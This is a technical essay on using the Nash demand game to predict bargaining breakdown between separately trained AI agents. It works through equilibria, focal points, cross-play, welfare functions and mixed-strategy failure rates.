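# The Nash Demand Game as a Predictor of Bargaining Failure Between Independently Trained Agents

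## The Nash demand game and two ways for agents to be independent

The Nash demand game, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a game from bargaining theory in which two players can share a prize. Each writes down a claim without seeing the other's. If the claims add up to no more than the prize, both players get what they claimed. Otherwise, each gets only the disagreement payoff, which is whatever a player receives when there is no agreement. The game is a very simple model of bargaining, with no offers, counter-offers or second chances.

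That bareness may suit a situation now arising in AI. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) describes two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them, then deploy those systems without coordinating. Several deals would benefit both companies, but each company prefers a different one. It is hard to know in advance whether the systems will reach any deal, and the demand game is an obvious first tool for guessing.

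### The rules and their equilibria

If the prize is 10 and the disagreement payoff is 0, players who claim 6 and 4 get 6 and 4, because their claims add up to 10. If both claim 6, the claims add up to 12 and both players get nothing. If they claim 3 and 4, they get 3 and 4, and the remaining 3 goes to nobody. Player *i*, who claims *x*ᵢ, receives *x*ᵢ if *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 10, and 0 otherwise. *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* (Duman and Trockel, 2020) sets out a general form in which a set of feasible payoff pairs replaces the fixed sum, so the prize need not be money.

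A pair of claims is a Nash equilibrium (here just "equilibrium") if neither player could do better by changing only their own claim. Claims of 6 and 4 are an equilibrium. If the player who claimed 6 asks for 7 instead, the total exceeds 10 and they get nothing; if they ask for 5, they get 5. The player who claimed 4 would also do worse by asking for more or less. The same reasoning applies to any claims that sum to 10, such as 5 and 5 or 9 and 1. Even 10 and 0 is an equilibrium, because the player who claimed 0 would still get nothing by asking for more. There are eleven such equilibria if claims must be whole numbers, and infinitely many if fractions are allowed.

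The game also has a bad equilibrium, in which both players claim all 10 and get nothing. Neither player can gain by changing their claim alone, because any claim above 0 still brings the total over 10, and a claim of 0 earns 0. *Random-Settlement Arbitration and the Generalized Nash Solution* (Anbarci, Rong and Roy) calls this the "chilling-effect" equilibrium, after a term from labour arbitration for both sides' reluctance to concede.

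An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Every exact division is Pareto-optimal, because one player can get more only if the other gets less. Claims of 3 and 4 are not, since both players could have had more. Duman and Trockel point out that, as long as nobody claims more than the whole prize, the only equilibrium that isn't Pareto-optimal is the one in which both players claim everything.

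Claims of 6 and 6 are not an equilibrium, because either player, on learning of the other's claim, would rather have asked for 4. So the most familiar kind of failed bargain, in which two fairly ambitious claims add up to more than the total, is not an equilibrium. It happens when one player aims at the division 6–4 and the other aims at 4–6, both of which are equilibria. Predicting disagreement from the demand game therefore requires some account of which equilibrium each player will aim at, and the rules alone do not provide one.

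### What Nash wanted, and what Schelling added

Nash looked for a unique agreement in his first paper on bargaining, *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which does not contain the demand game. He wanted "a definite 'solution'", meaning a statement of how much the opportunity to bargain should be worth to each person. He assumed two highly rational bargainers of equal skill, each with full knowledge of the other's preferences, and set the value of no cooperation at zero for both. He then derived a single answer from a few conditions that a solution should meet: the outcome that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. This gives the bargainers equal profits when they can pay each other in money and value it alike, but in other cases their gains can differ. In Nash's barter example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife, and on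 the utilities that Nash lists, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5.

Nash introduced the demand game in the second paper, *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). The abstract of a version he wrote for RAND in 1950 proposes deriving the solution twice, first from axioms and then by modelling the negotiation as a non-cooperative game. In the published model, each player first announces a threat, which determines what both will get if they fail to agree, and then states a demand. The demand game is that second move alone. Nash wrote that the game will generally have an "infinite number of inequivalent equilibrium points", and he obtained a single solution only by slightly perturbing the rules. Forecasting breakdown is thus a use of the game that Nash did not have in mind.

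People playing the game often manage without any such device. Thomas Schelling (1980, first published 1960) had an informal sample play the demand game in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Each person made a written claim to part of $100 without communicating with their partner, and both got nothing if their claims totalled more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50, and two others claimed $49 and $49.99. The definition of equilibrium does not favour $50 over $70. The even split works because it stands out and each player can expect the other to notice that it does. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point.

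Focal points depend on how players see the problem, so a change of wording can move them. Schelling also asked people to divide a $25 tax bill between one person with an income of $100 and another with an income of $150, again by written proposals. This is logically the same as dividing a sum, yet 7 of 10 people in the lower-income role and 5 of 6 in the higher-income role proposed that the two pay $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people proposed an even split instead. These samples are tiny, but later experiments support the same conclusion.

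Two focal points can also compete, leading players to claim more than the total available. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) describes a 1992 experiment by Mehta and colleagues in which pairs of people played a demand game over £10. The money was available only if the two pooled four aces that the experimenters had dealt between them. When each held two aces, 95% claimed £5. When one held three aces and the other held one, a split of £7.50 to £2.50 became a second focal point alongside the equal split. About half of those with three aces still claimed £5, but 24% claimed £6 and 12% claimed £7.50. Among those with one ace, 48% claimed £5. If these claims were paired at random, at least one pair in six would fail to reach a deal, even though both players stood to gain from one.

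### Policies, self-play and cross-play

An artificial agent chooses its claims using a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given what the agent has observed so far. For a single round of the demand game with whole-number claims, a policy consists of eleven probabilities, one for each claim from 0 to 10. For a negotiation over many rounds, it must give the probabilities of the next action for every possible history of offers.

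Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and reward. The agent acts and receives a number as its reward, and the learning program shifts the policy towards actions followed by high rewards. The programmer chooses the reward but does not mark any action as correct.

Suppose that two such agents start by claiming at random, with each whole number from 0 to 10 equally likely, and train against each other. A claim of *x* then succeeds with probability (11 − *x*)/11 and earns *x*(11 − *x*)/11 on average. Claims of 5 and 6 both earn the most, 30/11 or about 2.7. Chance in the early rounds can break the tie. If the first agent drifts towards 6, the second earns most by claiming 4, and the first then earns most by staying at 6. Another training run may settle with the first agent claiming 4 and the second claiming 6. Both runs reach a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, so each is a complete success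 when judged on its own results.

Researchers test policies in self-play, which pairs policies from the same run, and in cross-play, which pairs policies from different runs. In the example, self-play divides the full 10 in either run. Cross-play matches the first agent of one run with the second agent of the other. In one such pairing, both agents demand 6 and get nothing. In the other, both demand 4 and leave 2 unclaimed. The average total falls from 10 to 4, although each policy still does as well as before with the partner it trained with.

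The difference between the two averages is a standard measure. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) take a large gap to mean that agents rely on arbitrary conventions from their own training, and a small gap to mean that they coordinate as well with unfamiliar partners as with familiar ones. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) similarly describes self-play training as effective for coordination but often producing conventions that work only among agents that trained together.

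### Learning together and being trained apart

"Independent" has two meanings in this literature, and they lead to different expectations about disagreement.

In the phrase "independent learning", "independent" describes how agents learn. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the phrase for the simplest multi-agent method, in which each agent runs its own learning algorithm on its own observations and rewards and treats the others as part of the environment. The agents still share a training run, as the two agents in the example did. Each agent's environment keeps shifting because the others are learning too, which makes training unstable. The agents also adapt to one another. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that in one such method, independent Q-learning, the value an agent learns for an action depends on what the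 other agents did during training, even if it never observed their actions directly.

The word "independent" can also describe where agents come from. Stastny and colleagues use it this way when they describe agents that may be "trained independently and offline" before they interact in the world. These separately trained agents come from different training runs, often have different owners, and first meet after training has ended. Wolski and colleagues use both meanings in a single study. They test how well independently trained populations coordinate, meaning populations trained apart, but they train the agents with a method called independent PPO, in which "independent" refers to learning side by side.

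Separately trained agents resemble players making a one-shot simultaneous claim. Each owner fixes a policy without seeing the other's, and finds out only at deployment whether the two policies are compatible. Agents that learn together are closer to people who play the demand game thousands of times with the same partner. When their claims clash at 6 and 6, they lose one round and at least one of them is pushed to try something else, so much of their early disagreement may not show in the finished policies.

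The resemblance is limited because a claim in the demand game is a number, whereas a policy can respond to what happens during an encounter. An agent that opens by asking for 6 might come down to 4 after a few failures, if its training prepared it to. An owner commits in advance to the whole policy, including any willingness to concede, so two policies may start with incompatible demands and still reach agreement later.

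Training agents separately also doesn't guarantee that they will clash. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that, for driving policies from five separate training runs, cross-play closely matched self-play in success rate and realism. Perhaps streets and lanes provide enough focal points for separately trained policies to coordinate. Separate training makes incompatible conventions possible, but how incompatible they become depends on the task.

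Laboratory tests usually imitate separate owners by running one program several times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random events in training. *OvercookedV2* (2025), a study of agents in a cooperative cooking game, trained ten agents this way and tested every pairing. No two different policies had trained together. Real owners would also write different code. Wolski and colleagues checked whether that matters by training 176 policies from 22 variants of one program, all using Other-Play, a method meant to stop agents from settling on arbitrary conventions. After they dropped the 11 variants that did poorly even in self-play, cross-play scores averaged 4.89 between runs of the same variant and 4.85 between runs of different variants, which is not a meaningful difference.

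That is reassuring about code, but it concerns a cooperative game in which all agents receive the same reward and all owners have agreed on the training method. Owners who bargain over a surplus can disagree about which division is reasonable, and no change of seed or code will reproduce that disagreement. Stastny and colleagues call it normative disagreement when separately trained agents follow different principles for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. As a remedy, they propose norm-adaptive policies, which can act on more than one norm, or rule of acceptable behaviour, depending on what has happened so far.

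Two questions follow. The first is whether the demand game predicts when separately trained agents, facing several efficient ways to share a gain, will end up with none of them. The second is whether norm-adaptive policies avoid that failure with drawbacks their owners would accept. One drawback appeared in the experiments of Stastny and colleagues, where an agent willing to follow either of two norms ended up following its partner's whenever the partner would accept only one.

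## Deciding whether a task is a bargaining problem

The demand game models disagreement over a division, so it is only worth applying to tasks where such a disagreement could arise. Many tasks have several good outcomes that everyone likes equally. In others the players' interests conflict, but one outcome is plainly the reasonable one. Stastny and colleagues separate these cases with a taxonomy of games, which can serve as a test:

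1. List the Pareto-optimal equilibria. If there is only one, the players have nothing to choose between.
2. Check whether the players rank these equilibria differently.
3. Check whether the game is symmetric, meaning that every attainable payoff pair (a, b) has an attainable mirror image (b, a).
4. Find the outcome that each plausible welfare function selects. A welfare function is a rule that scores outcomes for both players together, for instance by adding up their payoffs.

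A game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria is a coordination problem if players who aim for different equilibria fail to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome. It is a pure coordination problem if the players' interests are identical, and a bargaining problem if their preferences over the equilibria conflict. Symmetry and the welfare functions indicate how hard a bargaining problem is likely to be.

### Three small games

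Stastny and colleagues illustrate the taxonomy with three games that differ only in their payoffs. Two friends want to go to a concert together, and each must buy a ticket for Bach (B) or Stravinsky (S) without consulting the other. In each cell below, the first number is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

| Choices | Pure coordination | Symmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky |
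|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Both choose S | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |
| They choose differently | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In all three games, both matching outcomes are Pareto-optimal, and both are equilibria because a player who switches alone gets 0. In pure coordination, the players don't care which matching outcome they reach. They can still fail to match, but neither has a reason to resist a convention that the other proposes.

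The symmetric game is a bargaining problem, since player 1 prefers Bach and player 2 prefers Stravinsky, but it is easy to solve. If both players watch the same fair coin and go to Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails, each expects 2.5. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, because the other player will follow it. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. Compared with both always choosing Bach or both always choosing Stravinsky, the coin leaves the total payoff at 5 and raises the smaller expected payoff from 2 to 2.5. Someone who cares only about the total therefore has no objection to the coin, and someone who cares about the worse-off player should prefer it.

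The coin has to be public, because two private coins would send the friends to different concerts half the time. Both policies must also read heads the same way, which is itself a small pure coordination problem. The coin is needed even though, as Stastny and colleagues point out, every finite symmetric game has a symmetric equilibrium. Without a shared signal, the symmetric equilibrium here is mixed, so the players randomise separately and sometimes choose different concerts.

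In the asymmetric game, the pair (4, 1) has no mirror image, because player 2 can never get more than 2. Three arrangements can each be defended on a reasonable principle. The sum of payoffs is highest when both players choose Bach (5 against 4), and the smaller payoff is highest when both choose Stravinsky (2 against 1). Tossing a fair public coin to choose the concert gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, and the product of those payoffs is 4.5, compared with 4 at either concert.

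### Four welfare functions

Four rules come up repeatedly in this literature. Let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be the players' expected payoffs, *d*₁ and *d*₂ their disagreement payoffs, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ the highest payoff each could get from an agreement that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement.

| Rule | Outcome it selects |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The largest *V*₁ + *V*₂ |
| Egalitarian | The largest value of the smaller gain, min(*V*₁ − *d*₁, *V*₂ − *d*₂) |
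| Nash | The largest product of gains, (*V*₁ − *d*₁)(*V*₂ − *d*₂) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | The Pareto-optimal outcome where (*V*₁ − *d*₁)/(*b*₁ − *d*₁) = (*V*₂ − *d*₂)/(*b*₂ − *d*₂) |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could gain.

To apply the rules to the asymmetric game, suppose the players share a lottery that sends both to Bach with probability *p* and to Stravinsky otherwise. Player 1 then expects 2 + 2*p* and player 2 expects 2 − *p*. The sum, 4 + *p*, is largest at *p* = 1. The smaller payoff, 2 − *p*, is largest at *p* = 0. The product, 4 + 2*p* − 2*p*², is largest at *p* = ½. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule requires (2 + 2*p*)/4 to equal (2 − *p*)/2, which also gives *p* = ½. Each player then expects 75% of their best possible payoff.

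The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules agree here because doubling all of player 2's payoffs makes the game symmetric. The outcomes (4, 1) and (2, 2) become (4, 2) and (2, 4), and both rules then choose the fair coin. Doubling doesn't change what either player would do, because it preserves every comparison that player 2 makes between outcomes and lotteries. Both rules ignore such changes of unit, a property called invariance to affine transformations, so they must also choose the coin in the original game.

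The utilitarian and egalitarian rules do depend on units. Multiplying player 2's payoffs by four changes the outcomes to (4, 4) for Bach and (2, 8) for Stravinsky. The utilitarian rule, which maximizes the sum of payoffs, then selects Stravinsky instead of Bach, and the egalitarian rule, which maximizes the smaller payoff, selects Bach instead of Stravinsky.

This matters in practice for trained agents because a programmer chooses the units of reward. An owner who reads the rewards as money sees an asymmetric game in which Bach produces more in total. Another owner who reads them only as a record of preferences may see a game that becomes symmetric when the rewards are rescaled, and expect a coin toss. Anyone checking for symmetry therefore has to state whether the two players' payoffs are comparable.

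Disagreement payoffs need the same care. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) observes that designers of learning agents must specify each agent's fallback but usually leave it implicit. If player 1 in the asymmetric game got 1 instead of 0 after a mismatch, the Nash product would be (1 + 2*p*)(2 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = ¾ instead of ½. Two owners who agree on the Nash rule can therefore still train their agents to expect different lotteries if they assume different disagreement payoffs.

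### Where the rules part ways

Changing units cannot make the next example symmetric. Garrido-Merchán considers two agents dividing a pie of size 1. The first agent's payoff is its share *x*, and the second's is the square root of its share, √(1 − *x*), so the second agent is risk-averse. The Nash rule gives the first agent 2/3 of the pie, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules both give it about 0.618. The utilitarian rule would give it 3/4, which maximizes the sum of the two payoffs.

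According to Garrido-Merchán, choosing among the four rules means choosing an axiom rather than an optimiser. All four select Pareto-optimal outcomes and treat the players impartially, but they differ in three other properties.

Only the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules are invariant to the units of each player's utility, so they suit people who doubt that one player's satisfaction can be measured against another's. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules both require such comparisons.

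Another is independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option shouldn't change the choice unless the new option is chosen. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule violates it. For example, a third concert could be added to the asymmetric game, giving player 1 nothing and player 2 a payoff of 2.5. None of the rules selects that concert, but it raises player 2's best possible payoff, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule reduces the chance of Bach from ½ to ⅓. The other three rules make the same choices as before.

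The last property is resource monotonicity, which requires that nobody lose when the available payoffs improve. Suppose Bach originally gave the players 2.5 and 1, and then improved to 4 and 1. Under the utilitarian rule, player 2's payoff falls from 2 to 1, because Bach now has the higher total. Under the Nash rule it falls from 2 to 1.5, and under the egalitarian rule it stays at 2. Stastny and colleagues say the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also has this property, but that is true only if the improvement leaves both players' best possible payoffs unchanged. Here player 1's best rises from 2.5 to 4, and player 2's payoff under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule falls from about 1.71 to 1.5.

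The list of equilibria at the start of the test also depends on whether the players can use a lottery. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2009), in *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play*, give an example with three possible contracts, worth (5, 60), (12, 20) and (36, 1). If the players must choose one, the Nash rule selects the first, whose product is 300, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule selects the second, because 12/20 equals 36/60. But a coin toss between the first and third contracts would give the players 20.5 and 30.5 on average, which is better for both than 12 and 20. The second contract is therefore Pareto-optimal only without a shared lottery, and whether the agents have one depends on what they can observe together.

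### What impartiality rules out

Not every Pareto-optimal equilibrium is one that a player could reasonably insist on. Stastny and colleagues consider a game whose two equilibria give payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). Neither equilibrium is better for both players, but it would be odd for player 2 to insist on (1, 11), since player 2 would gain only 1 and player 1 would lose 14.

Any impartial welfare function that rises when both players gain must rank (15, 10) above (1, 11). Impartial means that the score doesn't change when the players swap payoffs, so (1, 11) scores the same as (11, 1), and both players get more at (15, 10) than at (11, 1). For example, the sum is 25 at (15, 10) and 12 at (1, 11), the smaller payoff is 10 and 1, and the product is 150 and 11.

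This argument rules out outcomes only if the owners accept it. Player 2's owner would still earn one more unit at (1, 11) and might train an agent to hold out for it. Stastny and colleagues assume that owners are reasonable enough not to do this. They call this a minimal assumption, since owners would know that insisting on an outcome no impartial rule recommends risks a breakdown. The assumption is less safe when an owner expects the other side to give in.

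In the asymmetric concert game, an impartial rule can favour either concert. Both owners can train their agents in good faith, one to maximise the sum of the payoffs and the other to maximise the smaller payoff, and the agents will then go to different concerts. This is normative disagreement, because the agents use different welfare functions. According to Stastny and colleagues, all impartial rules accept the same fair lottery in symmetric games, so they expect this kind of disagreement in asymmetric bargaining problems.

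They add that the degree of disagreement varies, and suggest measuring it by comparing the highest attainable sum of payoffs with the highest attainable value of the smaller payoff. That measure is hard to use because the two values differ by 1 even in the pure coordination game, where the players have nothing to disagree about. Comparing what each player would receive under each rule is more informative. In the asymmetric concert game, moving from the utilitarian to the egalitarian choice halves player 1's payoff and doubles player 2's.

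The differences can also be very small. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (Shedlezki and Agmon, 2026) studies two travellers with separate destinations who pass certain points faster if they pass them together. Each commits to a whole route in advance. The paper gives an efficient way to list every equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both travellers. When there are several such equilibria, switching from one to another saves one traveller time only if the other loses some.

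Shedlezki and Agmon measure each payoff as time saved compared with travelling alone, and let the travellers share a lottery over routes. They apply all four welfare functions to thousands of randomly generated journeys on grid maps. In the cases with more than one equilibrium, each traveller's journey time was nearly the same under all four. These games can be asymmetric bargaining problems, but neither traveller would lose much by accepting the other's welfare function. They still have to choose the same meeting point, so the problem is close to pure coordination.

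### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma is different

Most research on cooperation between learning agents has used games modelled on the Prisoner's Dilemma, which pose a different problem from bargaining. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. For example, each might get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so in a single round the only equilibrium is for both to defect. If the game is repeated and the players care enough about the future, they can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate.

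The repeated game has many Pareto-optimal equilibria. For instance, the players could let player 1 defect unpunished in every tenth round, which would give them average payoffs of 3.2 and 2.7. Player 1 would prefer this to constant cooperation, so the repeated game passes the first two checks for a bargaining problem. But the game is symmetric, and all four welfare functions select constant cooperation. Stastny and colleagues therefore describe games of this type as having a single salient notion of cooperation. Owners who train agents separately can expect each other to aim for constant cooperation.

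Each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can gain by betraying a cooperative partner, but nobody can in the asymmetric concert game, where leaving the agreed concert earns 0. An agent that treats every unexpected move as betrayal will misread a partner who is following a different principle. Some tasks combine the temptation to betray with disagreement over principles, so success in the Prisoner's Dilemma is weak evidence about bargaining.

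### Turning the matrix into claims

If the pie example is played as a demand game, normative disagreement between the owners can cause either a breakdown or a modest loss. If the first agent's owner follows the utilitarian rule and the second's follows the egalitarian rule, the agents claim 0.75 and about 0.382 of the pie. The claims total about 1.132, more than the whole pie, so both agents get nothing. If the owners swap rules, the agents claim about 0.618 and 0.25. Both receive what they claimed, and about 0.132 of the pie is wasted.

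The asymmetric concert game can be put in similar terms. For player 1, choosing Bach amounts to claiming 4, and choosing Stravinsky amounts to claiming 2. For player 2, Bach is a claim of 1 and Stravinsky a claim of 2. The translation works for three of the four combinations:

| Player 1's claim | Player 2's claim | Demand game | Concert game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (Bach) | 1 (Bach) | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
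| 2 (Stravinsky) | 2 (Stravinsky) | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| 4 (Bach) | 2 (Stravinsky) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 (Stravinsky) | 1 (Bach) | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the last row, each player gives way and chooses the other's favourite concert, so both end up alone and get nothing. In a demand game, two players who make modest claims get 2 and 1, because players receive what they claim whenever their claims are compatible. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) makes this rule explicit in its formal version of the demand game.

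In *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, Hwang, Lim and colleagues use the name "contract games" for games like the concert game, in which players are paid only if they name the same contract. Naidu and colleagues connect contract games to demand games with a number between 0 and 1, the fraction of their claims that players receive when those claims total less than is available. The game is a contract game at 0 and a demand game at 1. Many real tasks probably lie in between, with modest claims leading to a deal after some delay or expense.

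This cell changes how risky it is to be modest. In the demand game, player 1 is sure to get 2 by claiming 2, and should claim 4 only if player 2 is more than 50% likely to claim 1. In the concert game, Stravinsky is not a safe choice, and player 1 should choose Bach if player 2 is more than 33% likely to choose it. Someone who models a contract game as a demand game will expect too much caution and count mutual concessions as deals when they are failures.

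The cell can also affect which agreement becomes customary. In *Conventional Contracts*, Young (1998) modelled large populations whose members usually choose the best reply to past behaviour but occasionally make random errors. In contract games, this process tends to settle on the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome in the long run. In demand games, the same kind of process settles on the Nash outcome, according to earlier results cited by Naidu and colleagues. Hwang and colleagues link the difference to the demand game's milder penalty for asking too little, which makes it easier for a population to drift towards lower demands. However, Naidu and colleagues show that both games lead to the Nash outcome if the two populations are equally large and players experiment only with asking for more, rather than erring in either direction.

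Anyone using the demand game as a forecast should ask what happens when both sides concede. If a buyer will pay up to 60 and a seller will accept as little as 40, they can make a deal, and the demand game is a fair model. It is a poor model when two companies' agents must adopt the same technical standard, because if each adopts the one the other company prefers, their systems are as incompatible as if each had insisted on its own.

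## Working out how much disagreement the demand game predicts

The rules of the demand game do not determine which equilibrium players will aim at, so they do not determine how often players will disagree. To predict a rate of disagreement, a forecaster has to assume something about how players choose when neither knows which division the other has in mind. The textbook assumption is a mixed equilibrium, in which each player picks a claim at random and neither can do better by changing their own probabilities.

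### Rates from mixed equilibria

Suppose the prize is 1 and each player claims either 0.3 or 0.7. A claim of 0.3 always succeeds, so it earns 0.3. A claim of 0.7 succeeds only against a claim of 0.3, so it earns 0.7*m* on average if the other player claims 0.3 with probability *m*. A player will randomise between the two claims only if they earn the same, which makes *m* equal to 3/7. Each player therefore claims 0.7 with probability 4/7, and talks fail when both do, which happens in 16/49 of games (33%). No other claim does better, because a claim between 0.3 and 0.7 succeeds exactly when 0.7 would but earns less, a higher claim always fails, and a lower claim earns less than 0.3.

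In another 9/49 of games (18%), both players claim 0.3 and leave 0.4 of the prize unclaimed. Across all games, each player earns 0.3 on average, which either could have secured by always claiming 0.3.

That calculation assumes that players receive exactly what they claim. Connell and Rasmusen, in *Splitting a Pie*, prefer a rule under which players with compatible claims share the whole prize in proportion to those claims, so that two claims of 0.3 earn 0.5 each. They treat a claim as a measure of toughness, and find it strange that two mild negotiators should leave part of the prize unclaimed. Their rule makes the modest claim worth more, so the ambitious claim has to succeed more often to match it. The condition becomes 0.5*m* + 0.3(1 − *m*) = 0.7*m*, which gives *m* = 0.6. Players then make the ambitious claim with probability 0.4, and talks fail in 16% of games, about half as often as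 before.

If the lower claim is *a* and the higher one is 1 − *a*, the failure rate is (1 − 2*a*)²/(1 − *a*)² when players receive exactly what they claim, and (1 − 2*a*)² when they split the whole amount in proportion to their claims.

| Possible claims | Failures if players receive their claims | Failures under proportional sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 or 0.55 | 3% | 1% |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 11% | 4% |
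| 0.3 or 0.7 | 33% | 16% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 56% | 36% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 79% | 64% |

Players can also mix over more than two claims. Connell and Rasmusen describe an equilibrium of the ordinary demand game in which each player claims 0.3 with probability 3/7 and otherwise claims an amount between 0.3 and 0.7, with larger amounts more likely. Bargaining fails in about 25% of games in this equilibrium, compared with 33% in the two-claim equilibrium, although both have the same lowest and highest claims and give each player 0.3 on average.

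Malueg (2010), in *Mixed-strategy equilibria in the Nash demand game*, showed that the players' sets of claims in such equilibria must be balanced, meaning that each claim in one player's set adds up to exactly the prize with some claim in the other's. Mixing between 0.3 and 0.6 is not an equilibrium, for instance, because either player could claim 0.4 instead of 0.3 without losing any agreements. Malueg also showed that, under some further conditions, any balanced sets of claims support an equilibrium in which the players use all of them. Balance does not limit how far apart the claims are. As *a* falls from just under 0.5 towards 0, the predicted failure rate rises from almost 0% to almost 100%, so every rate in between fits some mixed equilibrium.

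The split between the players matters too, because a low failure rate may mean that one player almost always claims a small share. In one of Connell and Rasmusen's examples of proportional sharing, player 1 claims 0.1 or 0.4 and player 2 claims 0.6 or 0.9. By their formulas, player 1 claims 0.1 in 93% of games and player 2 claims 0.9 in 72%, so they clash in only about 5%. (Their worked example assigns these percentages to the wrong players, but the failure rate is the same.) Player 1 earns 0.11 on average and player 2 earns 0.84.

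### From the concert game to a pool of trained agents

The asymmetric concert game has only two agreements, worth (4, 1) at Bach and (2, 2) at Stravinsky, so it gives a more definite answer. Suppose player 1 chooses Bach with probability *p* and player 2 chooses it with probability *q*. Player 1 is willing to randomise only if 4*q* = 2(1 − *q*), so *q* = 1/3. Player 2 is willing to only if *p* = 2(1 − *p*), so *p* = 2/3.

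The players meet at Bach in 2/9 of games and at Stravinsky in another 2/9, and they miss each other in the remaining 5/9 (56%). These failures consist of the 4/9 of games in which each player goes to their own favourite and the 1/9 in which each goes to the other's. The average payoffs are 4/3 for player 1 and 2/3 for player 2. Each player would do better by always meeting the other at the concert they like less, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 1.

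In a demand game with the same payoffs, where both players still earn something if they both concede, each player would hold out half the time and talks would fail in 25% of games. Mistaking a contract game for a demand game would therefore cut the predicted failure rate by more than half.

Mixed equilibria are also doubtful forecasts for trained agents because each player's probabilities have to keep the other player indifferent. If Bach became worth 9 to player 1 instead of 4, player 1's probabilities would stay the same, but player 2 would have to choose Bach with probability 2/11 instead of 1/3 to keep player 1 indifferent. An owner who trains an agent to play as player 2 has no reason to aim for that.

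The calculation is simpler for separately trained agents. Suppose that each training run settles firmly on one of the two concerts, so that its agents never randomise, and that a share *x* of runs settles on Bach. If player 1 comes from one randomly chosen run and player 2 from another, the probability that they choose different concerts is 2*x*(1 − *x*). This is 18% if nine runs in ten agree, 42% if seven in ten do, and 50% at most.

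The 50% ceiling is below the mixed equilibrium's clash rate of 56% because both agents come from the same pool. Owners who train an agent for only one role may favour the outcome that role prefers. If a share *x* of player 1's owners and a share *y* of player 2's owners train for Bach, the clash rate is *x*(1 − *y*) + *y*(1 − *x*). Shares of 2/3 and 1/3 give 5/9, the same 56% as the mixed equilibrium. If every owner trains for the outcome their own side prefers, the agents always clash.

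With more than two possible agreements, the chance of a clash within one pool is 1 minus the sum of the squares of each agreement's share of runs, or 67% for three equally common agreements. Only some of these clashes are breakdowns in a demand game. If a share *x* of runs settles on a 6–4 division and the rest on 4–6, only half of the mismatched pairs claim too much, so the probability of breakdown is *x*(1 − *x*), which cannot exceed 25%.

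A developer can estimate *x* from self-play alone by recording which agreement each run reaches. If 14 of 20 runs settle on Bach and 6 on Stravinsky, 84 of the 190 possible pairs of runs (44%) disagree. The estimate assumes that policies don't adjust after a mismatch and that the other agents' runs resemble the developer's. Game theory doesn't establish either assumption or the value of *x*.

### Nash's smoothing argument

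Nash had a way to pick a single equilibrium, and owners who all relied on it might seem to have no clash to fear. He replaced the sharp limit on claims with a gradual one. Let *h*(*x*₁, *x*₂) be the probability that two claims count as compatible. It equals 1 when the claims fit and falls smoothly but quickly towards 0 as they exceed what is available. With a disagreement payoff of 0, player 1 now wants to maximise *x*₁*h* and player 2 wants to maximise *x*₂*h*. At an equilibrium, neither gains from a small change:

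*h* + *x*₁ ∂*h*/∂*x*₁ = 0

*h* + *x*₂ ∂*h*/∂*x*₂ = 0

In each equation, the first term is the benefit of asking for slightly more and the second is the expected loss from the added risk. Together the equations imply *x*₁ ∂*h*/∂*x*₁ = *x*₂ ∂*h*/∂*x*₂. When the players divide a fixed sum and the risk depends only on their total claim, the two derivatives are equal, so the claims must be equal.

The argument also covers prizes that don't divide one for one. Any pair of claims that maximises *x*₁*x*₂*h* is an equilibrium, because with *x*₂ held constant, maximising that product is the same as maximising *x*₁*h*. As the smoothing shrinks, *h* approaches a sharp limit, and the maximising pair approaches the feasible outcome with the largest *x*₁*x*₂, which the Nash rule selects.

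The smoothed game predicts only a little disagreement. For a prize of 1, Duman and Trockel's function gives the probability of agreement as *h* = exp(−(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)²/ε) when claims total more than 1. With ε = 0.1, each player claims about 0.546 and talks fail about 8% of the time. With ε = 0.01, each claims about 0.505 and the failure rate drops to about 1%.

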